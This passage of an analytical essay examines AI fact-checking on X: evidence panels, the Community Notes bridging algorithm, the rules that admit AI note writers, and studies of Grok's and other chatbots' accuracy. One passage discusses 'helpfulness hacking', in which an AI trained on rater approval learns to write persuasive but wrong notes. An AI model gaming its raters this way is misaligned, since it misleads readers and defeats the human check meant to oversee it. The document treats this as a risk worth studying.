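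Evidence panels fall somewhere between the two. When a panel displays the 2017 footage, the reader practices weighing evidence but not finding it. A prompt to look elsewhere leaves both tasks to the reader. It probably builds the most skill, but it helps the fewest people immediately because many will scroll on. A platform could compromise by showing how the AI found the footage, so that a curious reader could use the same method on another clip.

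### Evidence that people can check

Readers who see the Kuwaiti footage can compare the reception desks, whereas the word "false" alone gives them nothing to check. Someone who has worked in that hospital can point out an error that everyone else missed. The evidence is therefore useful even if very few people examine it, as long as those few have a way to tell the rest.

This would hardly matter if a platform's only goal were to stop people sharing false posts. In *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media*, Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler argue against defining success that way. They want platforms to start from an epistemic perspective, which means asking what labels do for people's knowledge. A label that stops someone sharing the London clip but leaves them with no idea why it is false does well on the first standard and poorly on the second.

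However, a platform can show the verdict and the evidence together, as Facebook planned to do in 2016. The argument is therefore strong against bare verdicts but much weaker against verdicts with sources. To justify leaving the verdict out, supporters of the argument need to show that people stop examining the evidence once they have an answer. A data-checking task by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offers some support for this. Participants missed more AI errors when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had passages from the source.

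Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, tested alternatives to the plain warning label with 537 people in the United States. Each participant rated one health post from -10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw an assessment from a simulated AI assistant, and then rated the post again. Some saw the assessment as the word "true" or "false", and others saw it as a pie chart showing, for example, 80% true and 20% false.

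The assistant also gave different people different kinds of reasons. Some read reasons about the post's content (whether it agreed with scientific databases, its author's writing style, and how emotional it was). Others read reasons about its context (the source's reputation, the account's history, and the numbers of views, likes and shares). Each reason was one line, with no passage or link to open.

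Participants moved towards the assistant's view anyway, by an average of 3.4 points when it called a post false and 1.8 points when it called a post true. Those who saw the pie chart felt better informed and were keener to use the assistant, but Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in how far they changed their minds. Participants given reasons based on a post's surroundings felt less informed than those given reasons based on its content. How far their opinions moved did not differ significantly either, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that the two kinds of reason worked equally well.

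Tang and colleagues picked the percentages in the pie charts at random from a range on the correct side of 50%, so a chart might show 62% or 94% for equally well-supported claims. When the assistant leaned towards "true", higher percentages shifted people's views further, but when it leaned towards "false", the percentage made no detectable difference, perhaps because people took anything below 50% to mean simply "false". Readers have no way to tell whether a percentage was measured or chosen at random, though it may look more informative than a one-word verdict.

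Every version in this experiment included a verdict, and the assistant was always right. The results therefore help show how to present a verdict, but they cannot show how well people would do with sources alone. A small group of participants (6.3%) wanted more, and one complained that the assistant "did not give me resources to back that up". Tang and colleagues recommend a short indicator on the post, with fuller details behind a click. When the evidence is close to balanced, they suggest that the system indicate uncertainty and link to both perspectives. Readers would then get a verdict on clear cases and only evidence on the others.

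### When the AI makes a mistake

In one false positive, an AI marks a Kuwaiti newspaper's accurate post of the hospital clip as false. An AI that only supplied evidence would instead put the 2017 footage and AFP's article beside the post, and readers could see that both support the newspaper's caption. This approach avoids errors in which an AI finds the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

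Leaving out the verdict doesn't help when the evidence is wrong. The AI note writer that dated a 2025 protest in Boston to 2017 could have done much the same damage with a neutral panel reading "earliest known copy: 2017". The panel might even have done more damage, since people are used to arguing with verdicts but seldom think to dispute a date.

If finding good evidence is still the main difficulty for AI, as it was for the small model that Xu and colleagues tested, many of its errors will consist of poor evidence, which a panel passes straight on to readers.

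If readers give a signal less weight than a verdict, a correct signal will also change fewer minds than a correct verdict would. Whether signals are still the better choice depends on how often the AI is right, how many of the posts it checks are false, and how much worse it is to discredit an accurate post than to leave a false one alone.

### One post, three panels

The main objection to evidence-only AI is that a person or a program still has to choose the evidence. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, treats the curation, presentation and ordering of content as forms of power that platforms hold. If choosing evidence can lead readers to a conclusion as surely as stating it, an AI that only supplies evidence is still giving a verdict, but an undisclosed one.

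A good test is a claim from Nieminen and Sankari's sample, made by Senator Amy Klobuchar in 2019. She said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public mental healthcare beds, and that numbers were similar throughout the country. PolitiFact rated this "Mostly True". If this claim appeared as a post, an AI could put any of three panels beside it, all drawn from the figures PolitiFact consulted.

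- Panel A: An estimated 11.2 million American adults had a serious mental illness in 2017. By one count, Iowa has 64 public mental healthcare beds.
- Panel B: Iowa has 2 public mental healthcare beds per 100,000 people. The nationwide figure is 11.7.
- Panel C: All of these figures, arranged under the three parts of Klobuchar's claim, with a note that other ways of counting give Iowa more than 64 beds.

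None of the panels uses the word "true" or "false", and every figure comes from the same fact-check. But most people who see Panel A will probably think Klobuchar was right, and most who see Panel B will think she was wrong. In some ways this is worse than an explicit verdict, because a reader who doubts a "true" label knows what to dispute, while a reader of Panel A doesn't know that the nationwide figure exists.

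Panel C is clearly better, but it also involves choices. Beds per person may be the wrong comparison if Klobuchar meant that shortages, rather than numbers of beds, were similar everywhere. PolitiFact also found that 7.5 million people had received treatment in the preceding year, and including that figure would make the shortage look smaller. Uscinski and Butler objected to verdicts because somebody has to pick the context and the right context is open to dispute, and the same objection applies to Panel C.

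A panel can also sway readers just by appearing. If the AI adds panels only to posts it suspects, readers will soon learn to treat any panel as a warning, whatever it contains. Labels about AI origin already have a similar effect. LeeYouk cites a study in which these labels made people more sceptical of true claims shown with AI-generated pictures and more receptive to false claims shown with human-made pictures, apparently because they took the missing label as reassurance. A platform could avoid some of this by adding panels to accurate posts too, or by showing them only to people who ask.

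Despite this objection, evidence still differs from a verdict. Someone who reads Panel C can accept that millions of people need care, reject the comparison between states, and say which figure changed their mind, which a "Mostly True" label doesn't let them do. If a critic finds a better figure, the platform can add it to the panel without retracting anything. The platform could also publish the AI's searches and the sources the AI left out, so a suspicious reader of Panel A could see what was missing.

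The hidden verdict is also a much bigger problem for some posts than for others. For the London clip, someone who badly wanted the caption to be true would have nothing to put in Panel A except the caption, while any competent search that found the 2017 footage would include it. A panel with that footage would be almost as conclusive as a "false" label, and the AI's choices would have very little to do with it. With Klobuchar's claim, what readers conclude depends nearly entirely on which evidence the AI chooses. A platform could tell the two kinds of post apart by asking people who disagree about a claim to select the relevant evidence separately, and checking whether they select the same things.

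## The case for AI drafts that people of opposing views must approve

On a third view, software may find a post, research it and write a note about it. The note may state a conclusion, but the platform shows it to readers only if human raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this arrangement. Under its proposal, people and AI both write notes, the notes go into one pool, and only people rate them. Three of its nine authors work on Community Notes at X, which has since put much of the proposal into practice.

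### Why people should have the last word

The main reason to require this approval is legitimacy. Li and colleagues argue that people's trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it. The idea goes back to the start of Community Notes. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that around 2019 they saw three faults in existing fact-checking: it was slow, it covered too little, and many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. AI verdicts could fix the first two faults but not the third. Someone who suspects X of bias has no obvious reason to trust X's chatbot, but might take notice if people from both sides had approved the same correction.

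This only works if readers know how a note came to be shown. The Community Notes team tried many versions of the line above each note before choosing "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". When an AI drafted the note, "added" has to mean that readers approved it. Raters, at least, can tell which notes an AI wrote, because X marks them in purple text on the rating form.

Li and colleagues also want raters to catch the AI's mistakes. They think people are better than AI at judging breaking news, niche subjects and how readers will interpret a post. A rater who has worked in the Kuwaiti hospital can reject a draft that names the wrong city, tick a box for incorrect information, or write a competing note. Human writers can also cover whatever the AI overlooks.

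The third reason is openness. X publishes the notes, the anonymised ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can rerun the scoring, as De and colleagues and Laprevotte did. X's own AI writer is also open source, and Miller and colleagues report that it runs outside the company's internal systems and uses only the interface available to everyone. Outsiders can learn much less about why Grok called a particular post false. However, the published prompts don't reveal everything that a specially trained model has learned. This reason also may not apply to other platforms, since Laprevotte describes Meta's version of the scoring algorithm as closed source.

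### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

In the early pilot, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Raters from one side could meet that threshold alone, and because the code and data were public, anyone could work out how many "helpful" ratings a note needed. The bridging algorithm replaced this rule.

It treats each rating as a number: 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

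predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is this rater's leniency compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, after allowing for everything else in the formula. X uses this number as the note's score.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint, both on a single scale that runs from negative to positive. When they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

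The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. Two people "usually disagree" if they have tended to rate the same notes differently.

The software chooses all these numbers together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each of μ, i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. This fivefold difference makes the software favor shared viewpoint over note quality when explaining a helpful rating. Wojcik and colleagues chose it because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

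A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to reach Helpful status. In the 2022 version, notes scoring -0.08 or lower were marked not helpful, and those in between waited for more ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.20 and ten raters of average leniency all call a note helpful, five with a viewpoint of +0.7 and five with -0.7. A shared viewpoint can't explain why both groups like the note, so the software sets f_n to zero and credits the support to the note itself. The note scores 0.42 and clears the threshold. Now suppose all ten raters are at +0.7. If their leniency and viewpoint scores stay fixed, the software attributes more than half of the support to their shared viewpoint, and the note scores only about 0.18. A thousand more raters from the same side would raise that to only about 0.23, so even unanimous support from one side can never publish this note.

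### Why a well-liked note can stay hidden

The penalty on i_n also makes the number of ratings matter. Laprevotte gives a formula for this:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the mean residual, the average left over after the software subtracts the rater's leniency, the viewpoint term and μ from each rating. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings with a residual of zero, and real ratings gradually outweigh them.

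A note with an r of 0.60 scores 0.60 × 10 / 18.97, or 0.32, after ten ratings and stays hidden. If further ratings keep the same average, it reaches 0.39 after seventeen ratings in total. After eighteen, it scores 0.60 × 18 / 26.97, which is just over 0.40, and it can appear if it passes the other checks.

| Mean residual (r) | Score after 10 ratings | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
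| 0.80 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0.21 | No number is enough |

This protects readers from notes that a few friends have approved, but it also means that a favourable rating can push a note below the threshold. Suppose the note with eighteen ratings gets a nineteenth, a "helpful" from a lenient rater who shares some of the note's viewpoint. The formula already predicts most of that rating, so its residual might be only 0.30, and the note's score falls to 0.397, below the threshold. Laprevotte's alternative publication rule avoids this.

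A note must also have a viewpoint score between -0.5 and +0.5, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. A note that passes goes into a short preview period before the public sees it. X recalculates the scores every hour, so a published note can lose its status until two weeks after its creation, when the status locks. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them, so a note can now be published without meeting the 0.40 threshold.

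The software ignores some raters entirely. In the 2022 version, it first gave every note a provisional result, then dropped raters whose early ratings, made before a note had a public result, matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Counting only early ratings meant that nobody could build a good record by copying public results. The software also dropped people who had written too many poor notes, then scored everything again. These filters removed about half of the ratings. They keep out careless and malicious raters, but they would also remove someone who was often right when the consensus was wrong.

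The single viewpoint scale is also a simplification. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they had little data at the time. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model in two dimensions on 212.9 million ratings to test whether X is missing another axis of disagreement. For example, a note on vaccines might please both the left and the right but divide people who trust medical authorities from people who don't. A single left-right scale would count that note as one that opposing sides accept.

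### How an AI earns the right to propose notes

Raters are volunteers, and software can produce far more notes than they can read. X therefore makes each AI writer pass a test, then limits how many notes it can submit.

The test covers the writer's 50 most recent notes, which raters do not see. At least 95% must contain links that open, and an automated classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model X trained on raters' past decisions and the reasons they ticked. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

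That is a low bar, because a writer can pass even if 70% of its test notes score no better than the weakest fifth of published notes. The checks also do little to test accuracy, since a link can open and still have nothing to do with the claim. They screen out broken, abusive and opinionated writers, but raters still have to spot false notes.

After the test, the writer's daily limit depends on its *hit rate*, which Miller and colleagues define as the share of its recent notes that reached Helpful status minus the share that raters found not helpful. If 14 of 100 notes succeed, 4 fail and the rest remain undecided, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. The limit rises to 200 at 15% and to the maximum of 500 at 20%. A writer that only matched the average human contributor would be limited to about five a day.

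The limit can't rise above five times the writer's recent daily average, and it drops sharply when the quality of the writer's notes does. The writer may submit only five notes a day if raters found three of its last five decided notes not helpful, and only two a day if they found eight of its last ten not helpful.

A good record also gives a writer access to more posts. Every writer starts with the smallest of X's four feeds, which contains the posts users have signalled the most doubt about. To get a larger feed, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% or more, and no more than 10% of its notes rated not helpful. The largest feed also requires 100 more successes than failures over the previous 90 days.

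The rules reward an AI for predicting what raters will approve. Doubling its hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies its daily limit by ten. This saves the volunteers a lot of time, but it also means that the AI isn't penalized for an inaccurate note if raters like it.

### How X's own Community Writer works

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is subject to the same test and limits. Suppose people share the hospital clip again with its London caption, and it enters the largest feed.

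A model filters out most of the largest feed by estimating how likely each post is to end up with a published note, based on the text, the author's history, the post's age and how people are responding to it. It drops posts that few people will see, even if they are false, because a note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status. The remaining posts go into queues. The software processes the small feeds and the most promising posts first, and takes the newest posts first within each queue.

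**Drafting.** Two models then research the clip separately. One is Grok 4.20, with long instructions on what makes a good note. The other, CN Grok, is a version that X trained further on Community Notes data, and it also receives the sources users most often suggested when they asked for a note. Either model can decline to write a note. A model that does write one produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each model.

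Other AI models try to weed out bad drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the draft, with a lower bar when many users have asked for a note. Another compares the draft with 100 notes that recently succeeded and 100 that raters rejected or the writer deleted, to catch repeated mistakes. A third runs the screenshot check on the cited source. A draft that fails gets another chance, but must then pass three further checks in a row.

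When drafts from both models survive, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok, and on a random tenth of posts it may submit the other as well. If it first reviewed the clip within 45 minutes of posting, it may review it again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If a submitted note still hasn't reached Helpful status after one hour or three hours, it may write a new version, which it submits only if the changes are substantial.

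Once three people have rated a note, another model starts checking every minute whether the note is likely to succeed. It counts ratings separately for people with positive, neutral and negative viewpoints, so it can give less weight to three "helpful" ratings from one side than to three from a mixture. If success looks unlikely enough, the software deletes the note, which still counts against the daily limit.

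People decide which notes the public sees, but the AI strongly influences which notes they get to consider. It can also withdraw a true note after three or four ratings because it predicts that the remaining raters will dislike the note. This is less worrying because human contributors can also delete their own notes, and anyone can write a replacement.

### How Collaborative Notes revise a draft

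With the Community Writer, raters mostly accept or reject what the AI has written, while Collaborative Notes also let them suggest changes. A collaborative note starts when a note writer with a record of helpful notes requests one on a post. Grok reads the post, the replies, any pictures or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Automated checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or score poorly on an AI's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system can retry up to ten times.

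A contributor might then point out that the hospital clip comes from a veterinary hospital, or that the link leads to a copy of the AFP article. The system considers whether the story has changed and whether to adopt any suggestions. It also "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", in X's words, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. It readily replaces a version that raters found not helpful, but rarely replaces one with Helpful status unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

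Raters therefore decide whether to show a note whose content the AI controls. De and colleagues found that Grok adopted about 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. This difference is probably appropriate, but raters who disagree with the AI's choice can only vote against the note.

Each new version also counts as a separate note and starts without ratings. In the earlier example with an r of 0.60, a draft with fifteen ratings needs three more to reach 0.40. If the AI then corrects a mistake, the new version needs eighteen new ratings with the same average. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward.

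### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to this approach is that a note both sides find helpful isn't necessarily true. The bridging formula uses only ratings, so it gives a high score to a false note that raters on both sides like and a low score to a true note that one side dislikes.

Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, set out early on to find notes that were both "objectively informative" and "subjectively helpful". They warned that large groups might approve a misleading note that matched what they already believed. But they judged a note informative if people who saw it became less likely to agree with a misleading post. A persuasive note with a false explanation could pass that test too.

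Failure to publish accurate notes may be the more common problem. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in different languages, warns that bridging favours topics on which users can agree and may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. It cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. Published notes can also disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) attributes the system's fragility to partisan disagreement, motivated reasoning and coordinated rating. When a note loses its status because raters no longer agree, the change doesn't reflect the note's accuracy.

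The people who built Community Notes have two replies. Baxter argues that people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate, because each side looks for faults in notes that help the other. This is most convincing for concrete facts. Baxter and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier, which even bitter opponents can accept. Some evidence supports the claim. Outside reviewers found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, though those notes predate AI writers.

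Hostile readers are much better at catching mistakes that favour the other side than mistakes that favour neither. Suppose an AI drafts a note that wrongly says the hospital clip comes from Dubai instead of Kuwait. People who doubted the London caption would be satisfied, and people who believed it would have no particular reason to prefer Kuwait to Dubai. If the cited page looks respectable, both groups may approve the note. The same could happen with a technical claim that few raters on either side can check.

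AI could make such mistakes harder to spot. A careful tone and several sources used to suggest that somebody had done some work, but an AI can produce both for almost any claim. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI optimized for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive, apparently neutral and wrong. Their plan for improving AI writers adds to the risk. They propose training a model to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, combining the predictions into an expected i_n, and rewarding the AI writer for raising that number. The AI could then learn to exploit any gap between what raters like and what is accurate.

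They suggest giving raters AI help of their own. One AI would argue against a note by checking its sources and looking for contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. This might well expose the Dubai mistake if the first AI found the original footage. But it would also make raters rely on AI to judge notes, when their judgment is supposed to be a check on AI.

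The second reply is that notes were always meant to inform people as well as be true. Coleman asks whether there is any point in showing a correct note that won't inform anyone, and adds that a note people consider biased may reduce their trust in all the others. Baxter similarly says that a note is of limited use unless people with different viewpoints agree on it. The team avoids the phrase "fact check" because they see notes as context that readers can judge for themselves.

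This is a fair answer for readers who have already made up their minds, but most posts also reach people with no strong view. A true note that one side rejects could inform the other side and everyone in between, but the bridging rule hides it from all of them. This gives each side something close to a veto over corrections it finds uncomfortable. The rule works best when the facts don't embarrass either side much, or are so plain that even the embarrassed side accepts them.

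A platform could let someone override the veto, and professional fact-checkers are the obvious candidates. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. Many were happy for AI to help draft notes under human supervision, but they doubted that a politically mixed crowd would cancel out its own biases, especially when people take part for political reasons. They wanted to leave simple, low-stakes claims to the crowd and keep the difficult ones for experts. That division is sensible enough, though fact-checkers have a clear interest in it. But letting experts override the veto brings back the distrust that led X to build Community Notes, because experts would be deciding the claims on which the two sides are least willing to accept anyone else's decision.

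## How accurate AI verdicts are, and by whose judgment

All three views depend on how often an AI's verdicts are right, and measuring that requires deciding who sets the right answer. Researchers mostly use the ratings of professional fact-checkers. But when several fact-checkers rate the same posts, they disagree more than a third of the time, so no AI could always match all of them.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

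*@Grok Is This True?* provides the most extensive evidence, covering 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and dealt mainly with politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

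When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply, and at least one bot must have chosen a rating between true and false.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's public replies agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. Versions of Grok the researchers reached through its API, the programming interface for developers, did better than the public bot, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly below 64%. Some of the public bot's errors may therefore have come from how X ran it rather than from the model's limits. Timing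 could also explain part of the gap, if the researchers queried the API after more evidence had appeared online.

In a revised version of the paper from September 2026, Wack and Warren count 1,555,275 requests and have three hired fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between these rates shrank from 9.5 percentage points in the earlier version to 1.4, more because the fact-checkers agreed less with each other than because Grok agreed more with them.

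### What 64% agreement means

A rough calculation shows how much the fact-checkers' disagreement matters. Suppose every post has one right rating out of three (true, false or uncertain), each fact-checker independently finds it with probability p, and those who miss it pick either wrong rating equally often. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, so

p² + (1 − p)² / 2 = 0.64

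which gives a p of about 0.79. On these assumptions a perfect AI would match a fact-checker on only 79% of posts. Grok's 54.5% would mean that it was right about 65% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7% that it was right about 69% of the time.

These figures are only illustrative. Fact-checkers with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, in which case each is right less than 79% of the time. Some posts also have no single right rating. Even so, 54.5% agreement doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 45.5%. And if a company's AI agrees with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other, that doesn't show the AI is accurate, because it could be inventing facts on the posts where the fact-checkers merely differ over wording.

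Much of the disagreement between people seems to be of this milder sort. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts checked individual claims, and their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their written reasons showed that they mostly accepted the same facts but differed over how strictly to judge a claim.

A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was open to real doubt. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Readers who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether the claim was false, depending on how strictly they read it. Scoring the AI against the experts' verdict would count this case as an AI error.

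Wack and Warren found 152 posts that Grok had rated true even though X was showing a Community Note on them. They had a language model sort the 171 notes on these posts by what each objected to, and no human checked the sorting. In 57% of the notes, the objection was that the post's central claim was false, so either the note or Grok had to be wrong. In another 37%, the note's writer accepted the central claim, or at least didn't dispute it, and objected to the post's framing, missing context, a minor detail or a fact that had since gone out of date, so the note and Grok could both be right.

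The instructions given to a model also affect its verdicts. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check Grok's verdicts by judging only each post's central claim and ignoring loose wording and rounded figures. Of the 167 posts that Grok had given a mixed verdict and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity rated 100 accurate. The models' high agreement on Grok's "true" and "false" verdicts, 84% and 80%, comes from these lenient instructions.

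Models have more ways to disagree when a rating scale has more categories. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking service Lenz, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale. The models disagreed on 63% of them. In an earlier version of the test, which used four ratings, the disagreement rate was 67%. According to Digital Today, the models in that version were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

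Disagreement can reach 63% even when each model usually gives the standard answer, because one model out of five differing from the rest counts as disagreement. If each model independently gave the standard answer 82% of the time, all five would give it on only 37% of claims. The models agreed far more often when all of them were confident, which is a more useful finding. A platform could show a verdict only when several confident models reach the same one, and abstain otherwise, although the models could still share a mistake.

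An accuracy figure for a platform's AI should therefore come with the number of ratings the AI could choose from and how often the human judges agreed. It should also separate flat contradictions from small differences of degree. Fact-checkers would be unlikely to disagree about whether the hospital clip shows London or Kuwait, but they might well disagree about Senator Klobuchar's claim about hospital beds. An AI could be almost perfect on posts like the clip and still get a mediocre average because of posts like the senator's.

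### Who accepts the verdict

The Grok study also included a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. However, when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. This did not happen with verdicts from Perplexity.

So the reputation of whoever issues a verdict can matter as well as its content, as the designers of Community Notes feared with verdicts from a technology company. However, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that chatbots reduced trust in false headlines equally well whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. Grok may differ because it is a particular product whose owner, Elon Musk, many Americans already have an opinion about.

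Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and politically mixed crowds. Most of Grok's partisan users are Republicans, so it is hard to explain the pattern as bias toward its users' party. But users chose which posts to ask about, so these ratings can't be used to estimate how often each party's supporters post false claims in general.

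### War footage and other hard cases

The worst results for AI verdicts come from sets of hard cases picked by hand. These sets show where an AI fails, but the share it gets wrong depends on who picked the cases. A random sample of requests can show how often an AI errs on what people ask.

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published in June 2025, the online disinformation research group DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June. It used another AI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with checking information. DFRLab did not grade all 130,000, and its evidence of errors comes from a few viral posts that it examined closely.

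One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Its uploader dared people to check it with Grok. They tagged the bot 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies wrongly identified the footage as real damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% as real damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Its replies also cited the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the video, but the only text there was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

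Roughly one in three people who asked Grok about this video before the note appeared got a false confirmation. That 31% covers replies about a single video, so it is not Grok's overall error rate. Grok did much better on another viral post, which claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In the more than 170 replies DFRLab looked at, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

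Contradictory answers also occur on more ordinary posts. In Wack and Warren's random sample of requests from early 2026, Grok called 233 posts true in one reply and false in another. At most 4,530 posts in the sample received more than one true-or-false verdict, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of those posts, unless the model that classified the replies got some wrong.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a longer trial and published the results in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating. They put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Google's Gemini through the companies' APIs, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, but it does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

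Its list covers 33 errors from before publication, often made by several chatbots, and six from afterwards. Twenty-seven of the 33 were about pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real. Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks.

| Model | Errors it made or shared, out of 33 before publication |
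|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Fact-checkers had judged every claim in this trial worth investigating, and nearly all the claims were false or misleading. An AI that answered "false" every time would therefore have done very well. The trial is good for finding false negatives but provides almost no evidence about false positives, which matter more on a feed where most posts are accurate.

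The companies objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel most people never see, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's own articles were online by then, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered before anyone had checked the claims. OpenAI made a stronger objection, pointing out that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. The models may therefore have had no access to an AI-generated image of a political rally when ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus.

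Mantzarlis reasonably concludes from both kinds of evidence that Grok may well be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts. But he strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict.

### Which results from 2025 are out of date

The best-known figures from 2025 come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and regularly tries to get chatbots to repeat false claims. In June, it collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots about false stories then circulating. About 28% contained false information, 12% were non-answers, and 60% corrected the story. By August, NewsGuard found that the chatbots no longer declined to answer and gave false information 35% of the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that this was double the rate of a year earlier, and that developers had since given the bots web access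 and made them answer more prompts. Both changes made the bots more useful for some questions but more likely to repeat falsehoods on others.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, on ten false claims in January 2026. The chatbots still repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

In the test NPR published in August 2026, chatbots handled foreign propaganda surprisingly well. The result is more credible because NewsGuard researchers helped write the questions. The false stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots couldn't rely on years of fact-checks. The 2025 finding that chatbots repeat about a third of the false claims they are asked about now looks out of date for written claims from state propaganda. The size of the improvement is uncertain because NPR and NewsGuard chose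 different claims from those in the earlier audits.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports similar results. In 2026, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. Some made less dramatic mistakes, such as giving old figures as current or describing a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, and a few changed their answers from day to day. Such mistakes could still mislead someone checking whether they qualify for a benefit.

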